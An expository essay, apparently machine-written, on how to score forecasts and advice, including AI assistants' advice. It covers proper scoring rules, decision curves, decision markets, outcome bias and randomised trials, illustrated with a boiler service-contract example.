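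A developer who tests an AI assistant is in a similar position, since millions of people with different stakes may use its forecasts. A proper score averages over their decisions, and the developer can compute it from the forecasts and outcomes alone, without asking users what they have at stake or working out what they would have done otherwise.

But the tester still has to choose a score, and Levinstein shows what this choice involves. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. The *logarithmic score*, which charges −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, gives a threshold c the weight

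1/(c(1 − c)),

so thresholds near 0 and 1 count most. That roughly suits beliefs about whether one's house will burn down, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% should change how much insurance one buys. Even there the fit isn't perfect, because the score also makes much of the difference between one in a million and one in ten million, which changes nothing in practice. For rain and picnics Levinstein prefers a third rule, the spherical score, which puts most weight on thresholds near one half. The weights should reflect the size of the stakes too. If decisions with low thresholds tend to involve more money, they should count for more even if they are no more common.

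A prediction market shows how different one user's weights can be from the average. If a contract that pays $1 costs 80 cents, a trader's threshold is 80%, and she gains nothing from a forecaster who repeats the market price, however good his Brier score. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, therefore scored language models on market returns as well as on Brier score and calibration, using 1,367 real events. They also criticised earlier tests for asking models only for the most likely outcome and marking it right or wrong, which treats a probability of 51% the same as one of 99%.

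A tester can sometimes rank forecasters without choosing weights. Ehm and colleagues suggest plotting each forecaster's average loss against the threshold, in a plot called a *Murphy diagram*. If one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, that forecaster is better under every proper score. The curves for A and B coincide up to a threshold of about 9%. A's is lower from there to 46%, and B's is lower above 46%, so their ranking depends on the weights.

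An average can also hide people whom the forecasts harm. Suppose A starts saying 5% instead of 9% for the boilers he doesn't flag. His Brier score barely changes, from 0.109 to 0.110. But an owner who would lose $5,000 in a breakdown has a threshold of 6%, so she used to buy the contract whatever A said. Now she skips it when he says 5%, and her expected cost is $393 instead of the $300 she would pay if she ignored him and always bought it.

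Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a forecaster can do well on any single proper score and still leave some users much worse off than if they had relied on the overall frequency of the event. Good calibration protects every user from this in the long run, but it is a weak guarantee. If 30% of boilers fail, an adviser who says 30% about every boiler is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues propose measuring the largest shortfall against the overall frequency under any proper score within fixed bounds, and they give a forecasting method that keeps this shortfall small. A tester who cares about the worst-served user as well as the average one could report this shortfall next to the Brier score.

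### Thresholds that nobody has

The more common complaint is that the Brier score gives weight to decisions almost nobody makes. Half of its weight is on thresholds above 50%, where the contract would cost more than $750 to cover a $1,500 repair. Few people would consider such a contract at any plausible risk, yet these cases put B ahead of A.

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) discusses a small example of the same problem. An event has a 10% chance of happening. One model says 0% and another says 25%. The first has the better (lower) expected Brier score, 0.1 against 0.1125, although many people would prefer the second because it allows for the event. The derivation above explains the result. The 0% forecast misleads users with thresholds below 10%, and the 25% forecast misleads those with thresholds between 10% and 25%, a wider band. But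 if the event is a deadly infection with a cheap cure, most real users have thresholds below 10%.

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) makes this objection with a medical case much like that of A and B. A fifth of patients have a condition that kills unless doctors find it early, and the treatment is fairly harmless. One test detects 95% of cases but wrongly flags half of the healthy patients. The other detects half of the cases and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy patients. Doctors should prefer the first test, but the second has the better Brier score, 0.117 against 0.139.

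Assel and colleagues recommend *net benefit* instead. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, trace the method to a 2006 paper by Vickers and Elkin. For a threshold t,

net benefit = (share of true positives) − (share of false positives) × t/(1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of an unnecessary treatment relative to the benefit of a necessary one. At a threshold of 5%, it is 1/19, and the sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.169. The specific test has a net benefit of 0.098, which is worse than the 0.158 from treating everybody without a test.

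At a known threshold, net benefit is decision value in other units. For the homeowner, whose threshold is 20%, A's net benefit is 0.24 − 0.07 × ¼ = 0.2225, B's is 0.18, and that of always buying the contract is 0.125. Subtracting 0.125 from A's and B's scores and multiplying by the $1,200 that a miss costs her again gives $117 for A and $66 for B.

A *decision curve* plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. A doctor can find the threshold that suits a patient and see which model is best there, but the curve doesn't give a single number for choosing a model to serve many patients. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, compared decision curves with Brier curves, which plot the losses that the Brier score averages. At any one threshold, the same model is always best on both curves.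 The best model can differ when results are averaged over several thresholds, because net benefit holds the value of a correctly treated case fixed while the Brier curve holds the sum of the losses from the two kinds of error fixed, and neither convention is right for every group of patients.

Flores and colleagues answer the objection by averaging only over thresholds that somebody might have. For thresholds spread evenly between a and b, the average loss is

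(1/(2(b − a))) × [E(y − clip(p))² − E(y − clip(y))²],

where y is the outcome and clip moves any number below a up to a and any number above b down to b. (Their main text leaves out the 2, but it appears in their proof.) The clipping makes sense because nobody whose threshold is between 10% and 30% would act differently on hearing 77% rather than 31%. The score remains proper, but it is no longer strictly proper, since a forecaster loses nothing by exaggerating outside the range.

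For the boilers, contract prices between $150 and $450 for a $1,500 repair give thresholds from 10% to 30%. Mistakes then cost A's listeners an average of $93 and B's an average of $137, so A is clearly ahead, as he is for the homeowner.

Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal with real data on breast cancer risk. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is high enough, but published thresholds vary from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers compared four models, including one they had tuned to a threshold of 2%. The tuned model was the worst over all thresholds, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but it was the best between 1.66% and 3%, where its average loss was about 18% lower than the others'. Moderate changes to the range didn't alter the ranking.

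The objection is therefore right about the Brier score as people normally use it, but the repaired score is still proper. It also needs a defensible range. Doctors can argue about the range for tamoxifen because they know what the drug does and whom it is for. A developer may have no such range for a general-purpose assistant, and would have to group questions by the kind of decision behind them before setting one.

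### Weather forecasts and their users

Weather forecasters have the longest experience with these problems. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) publishes curves of *relative economic value*, which Richardson defines as

V = (E_C − E_F)/(E_C − E_P).

E_C is the user's average expense if she knows only how often the event happens, E_F is her average expense with the forecast, and E_P is her average expense with a perfect forecast. A forecast that doesn't help her scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For the homeowner, A scores $117/$210, or 0.56, and B scores 0.31.

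A yes-or-no forecast is most valuable to users whose cost-loss ratio equals the usual frequency of the event, because that frequency alone gives them no reason to prefer either option. For them, V is the share of events the forecaster catches minus the share of non-events he wrongly flags, which is 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B.

Richardson plotted such curves for forecasts from the winter of 2001–02 that predicted, five days ahead, whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. A single run of the weather model gave users with a ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but it was worth nothing to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of slightly different simulations, and the share that produce rain gives a probability. When users acted on that probability at their own thresholds, they all did better than with the single run, and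 a much wider range of them benefited. Much of this advantage disappeared when Richardson made everyone act at the same probability, such as 50%.

The curves also show that an average can mislead. For heavy rain of more than 20 millimetres a day, which occurred about 2% of the time, the forecast's value reached about 0.6 for some users with low ratios. Its *Brier skill score*, the overall value for users spread evenly over all ratios, was only 0.06. Researchers have estimated only a few real ratios, and nearly all are low: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. These few industries can't represent all users of weather forecasts, but if they are at all typical, assuming an even spread badly understates the forecasts' value.

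The choice of weights can affect how large an ensemble forecasters build. In Richardson's idealised calculations, adding simulations beyond about 50 did little to improve the Brier skill score, but several hundred could be worthwhile for rare events and users with mostly low cost-loss ratios. A weather service that looked only at the Brier skill score might therefore use too few simulations.

One of ECMWF's headline measures, the continuous ranked probability skill score, is an evenly weighted average over all cost-loss ratios and different amounts of rain. Palmer and Richardson reported that this score had doubled in 15 years, and described it as a doubling of the forecasts' potential economic value. That is a fair description for an imaginary population of evenly spread users, but the value for raisin growers and road crews could have grown by much more or much less.

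### What the argument assumes

The link between accuracy and value holds only if the advice is a probability. Advice such as "buy the contract" shows only that the adviser puts the chance of a breakdown above some threshold. The derivation also covers only events that either happen or don't. With several possible outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues show that a forecaster can be well calibrated on each one separately and still serve some users badly.

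The argument also assumes that people act on the forecast correctly, since the charges of c and 1 − c apply to a user who takes the precaution exactly when p is above her threshold. A homeowner who hears "15%" as "it won't happen" and one who hears it as a serious warning will make different choices, but the forecaster's Brier score will be the same. The score measures potential value, much of which the people in the deepfake experiment lost.

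Finally, the event must not depend on what the user does. Levinstein limits his argument to cases like rain, which doesn't depend on whether Alice takes her umbrella. He contrasts the probability of getting a promotion with the probability of getting it if you bribe your boss. Much of the advice people ask for is about outcomes that their choices affect. Suppose the service contract includes a yearly inspection that halves the risk of a breakdown. The homeowner needs two probabilities, 30% without the contract and 15% with it, but one winter with one boiler can test only the probability for the option she chooses. If an adviser warns her that the boiler will probably fail, and she has it serviced and it survives, a scorer who compares his forecast with the outcome will count the warning as a mistake.

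## Scoring recommendations when only the chosen option is observed

In the basic boiler case, the contract doesn't change the risk of a breakdown, so one winter shows what both choices would have cost. If the contract includes an inspection that lowers the risk, the winter's outcome tests only the forecast for the option the homeowner chose.

For a lot of advice, only the outcome of the chosen option is observed. Someone who takes a job in another city, for example, never learns how the old job would have gone. Weather forecasters rarely have this problem, because their forecasts don't affect the weather. But an adviser influences which option the client takes, and so which of his forecasts anyone can check. If his pay depends on accuracy, he may steer the client towards the option that will make him look most accurate.

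### The solar and wind example

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, imagine a company choosing between investing in solar and wind energy. It consults a *decision market*, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Experts take turns revising a public forecast for each option, and the company picks the option with the best final forecast. Each expert then earns the score of his forecast for that option minus the score of the forecast it replaced. Forecasts for the other option are void.

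The last expert to speak agrees with the market about wind but thinks it is far too optimistic about solar:

| | Market's probability of a profit | Expert's probability of a profit |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

If he is honest, the company invests in wind. He has saved the company from a mistake, but he earns nothing, because his forecast for wind is the same as the market's and his correction to the solar forecast is void.

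Suppose he says instead that wind has no chance of making a profit. The company then invests in solar, so his correction to the solar forecast is scored. The market charges twice the Brier score, and a forecast's expected Brier score is worse than an honest one's by the square of its error. The market's solar forecast was off by 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so the expert expects to gain 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9 by correcting it. He loses nothing by lying about wind, since nobody will find out how wind would have done. But the lie cuts the company's chance of a profit from 2/5 to 1/3.

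The Brier score is strictly proper, so it would have made the adviser honest about either investment on its own. It fails here because he can choose which of his forecasts the company will test. Checking his past record wouldn't expose him either, because the forecasts the company tested would all be honest.

### Leaving the choice partly to chance

One remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues prove that without this, a decision market can't make honest reporting about every option the strictly best strategy. Suppose two experts disagree only about an option the company is certain to reject. Any given report earns them both the same expected score, so the same report is best for both, but it can't be honest for both. There are exceptions with a single expert, but the researchers think these are too rare to be useful.

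Random choice is enough if the company also divides each score by the probability of the option it tested. If R(a) is the probability of choosing option a, and s(a) is the expected score of the forecast for a, the expert expects

Σ_a R(a) × s(a)/R(a) = Σ_a s(a),

exactly as if the company had tried every option. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If any question might be the one, and the rarely graded questions count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

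Suppose the company picks the option with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time. An honest expert still expects to gain 2/9 (about 0.22) for correcting the solar forecast. Saying that wind has no chance now lowers his expected score by 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32, whichever option his forecasts favour, so he does better by telling the truth.

This method requires the company to sometimes make the investment it believes is worse. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects that people often can't commit to choosing at random when one of the options is bad enough, and may not know the exact probabilities the method needs. Making the bad options very unlikely doesn't fully solve this when the adviser is an AI model in training, because the rarer an option is, the more data the training needs. A developer could perhaps randomise between two recipes, but not whether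 someone with chest pain goes to hospital or stays at home.

### Asking only for a recommendation

Chen and colleagues also suggest a simpler arrangement. The company asks one expert what to do and promises him a percentage of the profit. He then wants whatever the company wants, and the company can follow his advice every time.

But clients usually want to know what is likely to happen as well as what to do. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how much of this information a client can buy. In their model, an expert recommends an option and states a probability for each of its possible outcomes. The client follows the recommendation, sees the outcome ω, and pays the expert s(P̂, ω), where P̂ is the expert's stated forecast. The payment rule s is called a *decision scoring rule*. It is proper if the expert maximizes his expected pay by recommending the option that is best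 for the client and forecasting its outcome honestly.

The Brier score fails this test. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the best option leads to one of m equally likely outcomes, while another option is certain to lead to a bad outcome. If the Brier score is arranged so that higher is better, an honest expert expects a score of 1/m for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the bad option, so he will always recommend the bad option.

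The same thing could happen to the neighbour who can fix his own boiler for $600 and should therefore go without the contract. Suppose he pays an adviser by the Brier score for forecasting whether he will have a repair bill. Without the contract, the chance of a bill is 30%, so even an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With the contract, he certainly won't have a bill, so the adviser can forecast that perfectly and get no penalty. The adviser therefore tells him to buy the contract, which leaves him $120 worse off on average.

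### Shares in the client's project

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no rule can avoid this problem while paying for a detailed forecast. A proper rule can give the expert a strict incentive to recommend the best option and to state its expected utility, but not to be honest about anything else in the distribution of its outcomes. More exactly, suppose the expert believes the distribution P, and a false distribution P̂ has the same expected utility and rules out nothing that P allows. He then expects the same payment for reporting either. (The theorem sets aside cases where the expected utility is as high or as low as any outcome could make it.)

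For example, suppose a boiler can have a small fault that costs $600 or a large one that costs $1,500. An adviser believes the chances are 5% for the small fault and 10% for the large one, and tells the owner to skip the contract. The expected bill is $30 + $150 = $180. If he reports 25% and 2% instead, the expected bill is $150 + $30, still $180. If utility is proportional to money, no proper rule makes him expect a worse score for this lie, even though the owner may want to know how likely a $1,500 bill is so that she can keep enough in the bank.

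The proof depends on the expert being able to choose which option he forecasts. Suppose two options had the same expected utility but an honest expert earned more by recommending one of them. He would still recommend it if it were slightly worse than the other, so the rule wouldn't be proper. Honest pay, meaning the expected pay from an honest report, can therefore depend only on expected utility. The expected pay from any fixed report is a linear function of the true probabilities, never exceeds honest pay, and equals it when the report is true. Honest pay is constant among distributions with the same expected utility. A linear function that never exceeds a constant but reaches it at an interior point must equal it everywhere, so the report earns the same whichever of these distributions is true.

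The limit matters only if there are at least three possible outcomes. With two, the probability can be worked out from the expected utility. The limit also has an exception for clients who don't maximise expected utility. Chen and colleagues show that an expert can be given a strict reason to reveal both the best option and its full forecast if the client's preferences are strictly convex. Roughly, this means that she dislikes tossing a coin to choose between two gambles she likes equally, whereas someone who maximises expected utility doesn't mind.

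Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper scoring rule in this setting amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project. Each share pays, say, $1 per unit of utility she ends up with. Owning any positive number of shares makes him want to recommend the best option. To find out how good he expects it to be, she can let him buy shares at a rising price. He buys until the next share would cost more than he thinks it is worth, so the point where he stops reveals his estimate.

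One of the simplest such rules pays

s(m, y) = my − m²/2,

where m is the utility the expert predicts and y is the utility the client gets. If the true expected utility of the recommended option is μ, he expects mμ − m²/2. This is highest when m = μ, and it then equals μ²/2. If μ is always positive, he does best by recommending the option with the highest μ and stating μ honestly.

Suppose the neighbour has put aside $600 for his boiler, and each unit of utility is $100 left over in spring. The contract leaves him with 3 units for certain. Going without it leaves him with 6 units 70% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 4.2. Under this rule, the adviser expects to earn $4.50 if he recommends the contract and $8.82 if he recommends going without, so he now gives the right advice. If he exaggerates by predicting 5 units, his expected pay falls to $8.50.

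### What this means for a test

A tester who scores an AI assistant by how its recommendations turn out is in the same position as the client. The score can reward good recommendations and honest estimates of how well things will go overall, but it can't also give a strict reward for accurate statements about particular risks without biasing some recommendations towards predictable options. Testers who want accurate statements about risks and costs therefore need to check them separately, as a later section discusses.

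A tester might accept a small distortion instead. Suppose the neighbour's adviser gets 1% of the money left over, less $1 times the Brier score of his forecast. An honest yes-or-no forecast has an expected Brier score between 0 and 0.25, so the penalty can change his recommendation only if the riskier option is better by less than $25. Going without the contract is $120 better, so he would still recommend that. But such a small penalty hardly rewards accuracy, since misstating a probability by ten percentage points costs him one cent. A penalty of $10 times the Brier score would reward accuracy more, but he would then tell the neighbour to buy the contract.

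It is safer to have different experts make the recommendation and the forecast. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, one expert recommends an option and is paid in proportion to the client's utility, while another forecasts what will happen if she follows the recommendation and is paid according to the Brier score. The forecaster can't change the client's choice, so he has no reason to favour predictable options.

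The difficulty disappears if the tester knows what would have happened under every option. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, a paper on paying for advice from language models, describes scoring a recommendation by the value the recommended option would have had in the actual state of the world, whether or not the client took it. This score rewards the best recommendation as long as the advice doesn't affect the state used for scoring. The basic boiler case meets this condition, as does a simulated case in which the tester has fixed each option's result in advance. In the simulated case, the tester can also score a forecast for every option with an ordinary proper rule. Missing results are mainly a problem for scores based on what happens to real users.

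### Clients who don't follow, and results nobody can see

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the client always does what the expert recommends. If she doesn't, the result shows how her own choice turned out, and a scorer who attributes it to the expert may reward or blame him for something he advised against.

Shares can also encourage exaggeration if the adviser expects the client to discount what he says. Suppose the homeowner ignores any risk below 50%. An adviser who owns a share of her savings and believes the risk is 30% has a reason to tell her 60%, because she will then buy the contract, as she should. She makes the right decision but has a false belief about her boiler, which might lead her to replace it too early.

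The model also assumes that the client can see how much utility she got. She doesn't have to write down her values in advance, since she could judge the result afterwards, but this may take years if the advice was to move across the country. A developer would probably have to use a quicker measure, such as a satisfaction rating, and the assistant's reward would then in effect be a share of that rating. Hudson points out that rewarding advice by utility can also fail if the outcome changes what the client wants or her ability to report honestly.

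Della Penna considers an adviser whose report influences its own evaluation. This could easily happen if a language model reads the advice and decides how well it worked. He shows that honest advice remains the best policy if

m > D + 2Lε.

Here m is the least that a misleading report loses in expected score when the evaluation is independent of the report, and D is the most the adviser could gain from the decision itself. L is the range of possible payments, and ε limits how far the evaluation's probabilities can depart from those of an independent one. If payments run from $0 to $100 and a misleading report loses at least $10, a departure of five percentage points is enough to break the guarantee even when D is zero. Paying more doesn't make the guarantee tolerate a larger departure, because it raises m and L in proportion, but it can help outweigh a fixed D.

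### Advisers with a stake in the decision

Many human advisers gain from the decision itself. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* gives the example of a division head who forecasts demand for a product that her division would develop. It proposes a *compensation rule*, which pays the expert an ordinary proper score minus whatever she gains from the decision. Her total reward is then just the proper score, so she has no reason to mislead. The model covers only events that the decision doesn't affect, as in the basic boiler case.

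Suppose a repairman earns a $50 commission if the homeowner buys the contract, and she pays him $100 minus $100 times his Brier score for forecasting a breakdown. He can get her to buy by forecasting just over a 20% chance of a breakdown. Even if he is sure that the boiler won't fail, this lie lowers his expected payment from her by only about $4. She can cancel the commission's effect by paying him $50 less whenever she buys.

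The weakness is that the client has to know what the repairman stands to gain. Boutilier proves that if she knows each of his possible gains to within some margin, his expected profit from lying is at most twice that margin. Her loss can be much larger. If the commission is really $51, the extra $1 is enough to make him exaggerate whenever he thinks the chance is between 10% and 20%. At 10%, his exaggeration costs her $150 on average. Boutilier's remedy is a score that punishes misreporting more heavily near the thresholds where her decision would change, especially where a wrong decision would cost her a lot.

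He also considers keeping the client's threshold secret. This makes lying less attractive, since the expert can't be sure that a given lie will change the decision, but it doesn't remove the temptation.

### Making advisers compete

Hudson's solution is to score two or more predictors against each other. Each predictor forecasts the outcome of every option. The client chooses, and predictor i receives

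S_i = s(p_i, ω) − the average of s(p_j, ω) over the other predictors,

where s is a strictly proper score and p_i is predictor i's forecast for the chosen option. The scores always add up to zero.

This removes the reward for choosing a predictable option. If one predictor persuades the neighbour to buy the contract, both can forecast his repair bill perfectly, so neither scores better than the other. The client also has to be optimistic, acting on the most favourable forecast she has heard for each option. Otherwise, a predictor could give the best option a falsely bad forecast and never be tested on it. Suppose one predictor says that the neighbour has a 90% chance of a repair bill without the contract, and the other honestly says 30%. The neighbour acts on the 30% forecast and goes without the contract, and the liar's expected Brier penalty is 0.36 higher than his rival's.

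If all the predictors know the true probabilities, Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the client takes her best option and the predictors are honest about it. They have no incentive to lie about the rejected options, but no strict incentive to be honest about them either. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Unlike shares, such a rule doesn't require the scorer to know how much the client values each outcome.

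In a small simulation with eight options and eight outcomes, Hudson trained neural networks to predict the result of the option the client chose, and the training let them learn to influence that choice. They became better at predicting the result of the chosen option but worse across all the options, and the client's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and utility both kept rising.

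Hudson's proof assumes that all the predictors know the same things, so it doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem for several experts, which allows each expert to have almost any kind of private information. Two copies of one AI model come close to meeting Hudson's assumption, but they are also likely to make the same mistakes, which a zero-sum score can't penalise.

Competition may also help in choosing what to tell the client. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a manager deciding whether to replace an old software system. Her utility is 10 if the system exceeds its target, 9 if it meets the target, 5 for a minor failure and 0 for a major one.

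| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% | 7.6 |
| New system | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 7.45 |

She should keep the old system. But if an adviser tells her only the total chance of failure, and she assumes that half of all failures are minor, the old system seems worth 7.1 and the new one about 7.8. She then wrongly chooses the new system, although everything the adviser said was true.

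Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can give a single adviser a strict incentive to mention exactly the distinctions that matter. Sometimes none of them matter, and the shortest answer must then score best. But the adviser could give the same short answer when something did matter, and the client wouldn't know. They propose letting a second adviser add detail. If this changes the client's decision, the second adviser gains and the first loses. In equilibrium, the first adviser gives the simplest account that leads to a decision no further detail would change.

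Researchers tested the idea on Claude Opus 5, which had to propose tests that would help a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, pick the better of two programs without seeing the code. When asked only for tests, Opus gave nearly 14 on average. Insisting on brevity and relevance cut this to just under two, but Sonnet then chose less accurately. Telling Opus to act as if competing under the second-opinion rule, or a variant that allows a rebuttal, led to more accurate choices with fewer tests than the ordinary prompts did. Describing the competition was enough to improve the advice, since no second adviser ever replied.

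## Judging a decision by its quality or by its outcome

Adviser A gives the homeowner's boiler the all-clear, so she skips the service contract. In January the boiler breaks down and she pays $1,500. Her sister also skips the contract, without asking anyone for advice, and her boiler runs all winter. The homeowner made the better decision despite her worse result, because after A's all-clear her chance of a breakdown was only 9%, well below her 20% threshold. Her sister accepted a 30% chance of a $1,500 bill to save $300.

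*Decision quality* is how sound a choice was, given what the person knew or could reasonably have found out. *Outcome quality* is how well things turned out. *The Clarity Test*, a tribute to Ronald Howard by the consultancy SDG, reports that he wrote in 1968 that people should judge a decision only by the process and information behind it at the time, not by its outcome. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes Ward Edwards, another decision analyst, who called a decision "a bet" that people should judge by the stakes and the odds.

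What the homeowner could reasonably have found out depends on how much the information cost. Buying the contract without consulting A was a small mistake if he charged $60 for his inspection, but the right decision if he charged $80.

Over a single winter, the worse decision usually has the better outcome. For someone with no advice, going without the contract is a mistake, even though it costs less in seven winters out of ten.

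In *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Helzner (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that sort insurance claims. If a tester labels a decision correct because the claim later settled quietly, the label partly reflects luck. Helzner suggests also testing whether a system's choices respond properly to changes in probabilities and stakes. For example, a tester could raise the price of the boiler contract from $300 to $500. With a 30% chance of a breakdown, the expected bill is $450, so the assistant should stop recommending the contract. The tester can score this response without waiting to see whether the boiler breaks down. But an assistant that wrongly put the chance at 5% could respond to prices just as consistently and still give bad advice, so the tester would also have to check its probabilities.

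### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey tested whether people who aren't decision analysts judge decisions separately from their outcomes. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided on a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. On average, students rated the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised ratings by 0.70. Nearly half of the pairs got equal ratings, partly because many students remembered and repeated their earlier answers.

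The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so another experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated the choices from −30 to 30. When a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, they rated his choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected the ratings even when he took the $200 instead. That choice averaged 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if he would have won.

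The last experiment is the closest to choosing an adviser. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let another student pick gambles for both of them. That student had already chosen twice between an ordinary deck of cards and a "mystery" deck with an unknown share of red cards. A red card won each of them $20. In one version, the student drew a black card from the mystery deck, switched to the ordinary deck and lost again. Switching was sensible, because the black card suggested that the mystery deck had few red cards. In another version, the student won with the mystery deck, switched anyway and won again. Switching made less sense in that case. After the two wins, 13 people became more willing to let the student decide and 1 became less willing. After the two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

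*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even among the 44 people who said outcomes shouldn't count, the averages were 1.71 and 0.96. Most participants thought outcomes should count, whereas most of the students in 1988 had thought they shouldn't. Some people may use "good decision" to mean one that turned out well, and by that standard they aren't making a mistake. Either way, ratings that users give after learning the result will partly measure luck.

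Outcomes can still be fair evidence about an adviser. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that someone who doesn't know what a decision maker knew can reasonably learn something from the result. Suppose the homeowner has an inspection report but can't tell whether A or the less sensitive adviser B wrote it, and thinks each equally likely. She follows it and ends up with an uncovered breakdown. This happens to 6% of A's clients and 12% of B's, so she now has sound but weak evidence that B wrote the report, with odds of two to one.

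### How many outcomes it takes

A tester who scores advisers by their clients' actual costs needs a lot of clients. A's clients pay $183 on average and B's pay $234, a difference of $51. But an individual client pays $0, $300 or $1,500, so the standard deviations are much larger than the difference, at about $360 for A and $481 for B. The usual formula for the number of clients each adviser needs is

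n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ_A² + σ_B²)/δ²,

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations and δ is the difference in average cost. The constants give the tester an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of finding one when there is none. The answer is about 1,090 clients per adviser, or 2,180 winters' worth of boilers. Most of the information comes from the roughly 65 uncovered breakdowns among A's clients and 130 among B's.

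If both advisers inspected the same boilers and made their errors independently, about 585 boilers would be enough, because much of the luck would affect both equally. Both advisers can be scored on the same boilers only because their advice doesn't affect whether a boiler fails.

The number of clients needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks. To detect a difference of $5.10 with the same spread of costs, the tester would need about 109,000 per adviser. A developer whose assistant has millions of users could find that many, but would still have to learn what each user did and what it cost them.

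### What would have happened without the advice

Even with perfect records of costs, a tester needs a baseline to say what the advice was worth. A is worth $117 to the homeowner, who would have bought the contract anyway, but $267 to her sister. If a share s of A's clients are like the sister, and everyone follows his advice, his average value is

$117 + $150s.

The baseline doesn't matter when comparing two advisers with the same clients. B is worth $66 to the homeowner and $216 to her sister, and A is worth $51 more than B to each of them. But if B's clients are like the sister and A's are like the homeowner, B will appear to help people far more than A. An AI assistant whose users are unusually well informed could appear less helpful than others for the same reason.

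The right baseline depends on the question. To find out how much an assistant has improved people's lives, a tester should compare it with what they would have done without it, including asking a friend or searching the web. To find out how much the assistant adds by inspecting the evidence, the tester should compare it with the best choice someone could make from the general odds. By this second baseline, A is worth $117 to both sisters.

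### Giving out advice at random

A tester can measure the effect of advice by giving it to a random half of a large group, since he can't watch the same person make the same decision both with and without it. On average, the two halves would have decided equally well without the advice, so any systematic difference between them is the effect of the advice.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to judges' bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge decides whether to require cash bail from an arrested person or release them without a deposit. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risks that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and the county combines these scores into a recommendation.

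The judge can err by releasing without bail someone who then commits a new crime, or by requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake, since bail may have changed how the person behaved.

Random provision gets around this problem. Everyone who would have stayed out of trouble without bail either gets bail unnecessarily or goes free safely, so

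share given unnecessary bail + share released safely = share who would have stayed out of trouble.

Randomisation makes the share of defendants who would be safe to release equal, on average, in the cases with and without the recommendation. Each of these defendants is either released or given unnecessary bail, so if the recommendation raises safe releases by three percentage points, it must reduce unnecessary bail by three points. The researchers can measure this change without knowing how common unnecessary bail is in either group.

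The same method works for the boilers. Suppose that without advice, half of all owners would buy the contract, whatever the state of their boiler. Then 15% of owners have an uncovered breakdown and 35% safely go without a contract. If they all follow A, these figures become 6% and 63%. For every 100 owners, A prevents 9 uncovered breakdowns and 28 unnecessary contracts. At $1,200 and $300 each, that is worth $192 per owner, halfway between $117 and $267. Comparing the owners' average bills gives the same answer. The bail trial had no bills to compare, because the court's records don't show the harm of unnecessary bail.

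The trial's data covered 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of them, and agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often in those cases. But the recommendation didn't significantly reduce either kind of mistake, overall or for any group examined. One reason may be that the formula was harsher than the judge. Following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail, and so would following Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts.

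These were interim results, and a small improvement could have gone undetected in a sample of this size. They do show that advice can change decisions without improving them. But they concern one formula in one county, so we can't tell from them whether newer AI systems would help judges.

The method also assumes that the recommendation affects people only through the judge's decision, which is why the trial kept arrestees from knowing whether the judge had seen it. An assistant that advises people about their own lives can easily break this assumption. For example, A's warning might lead the homeowner to run her boiler more gently, which would change its chance of failing. A randomised comparison of average bills would still measure the whole effect, but the calculation of unnecessary contracts would no longer work.

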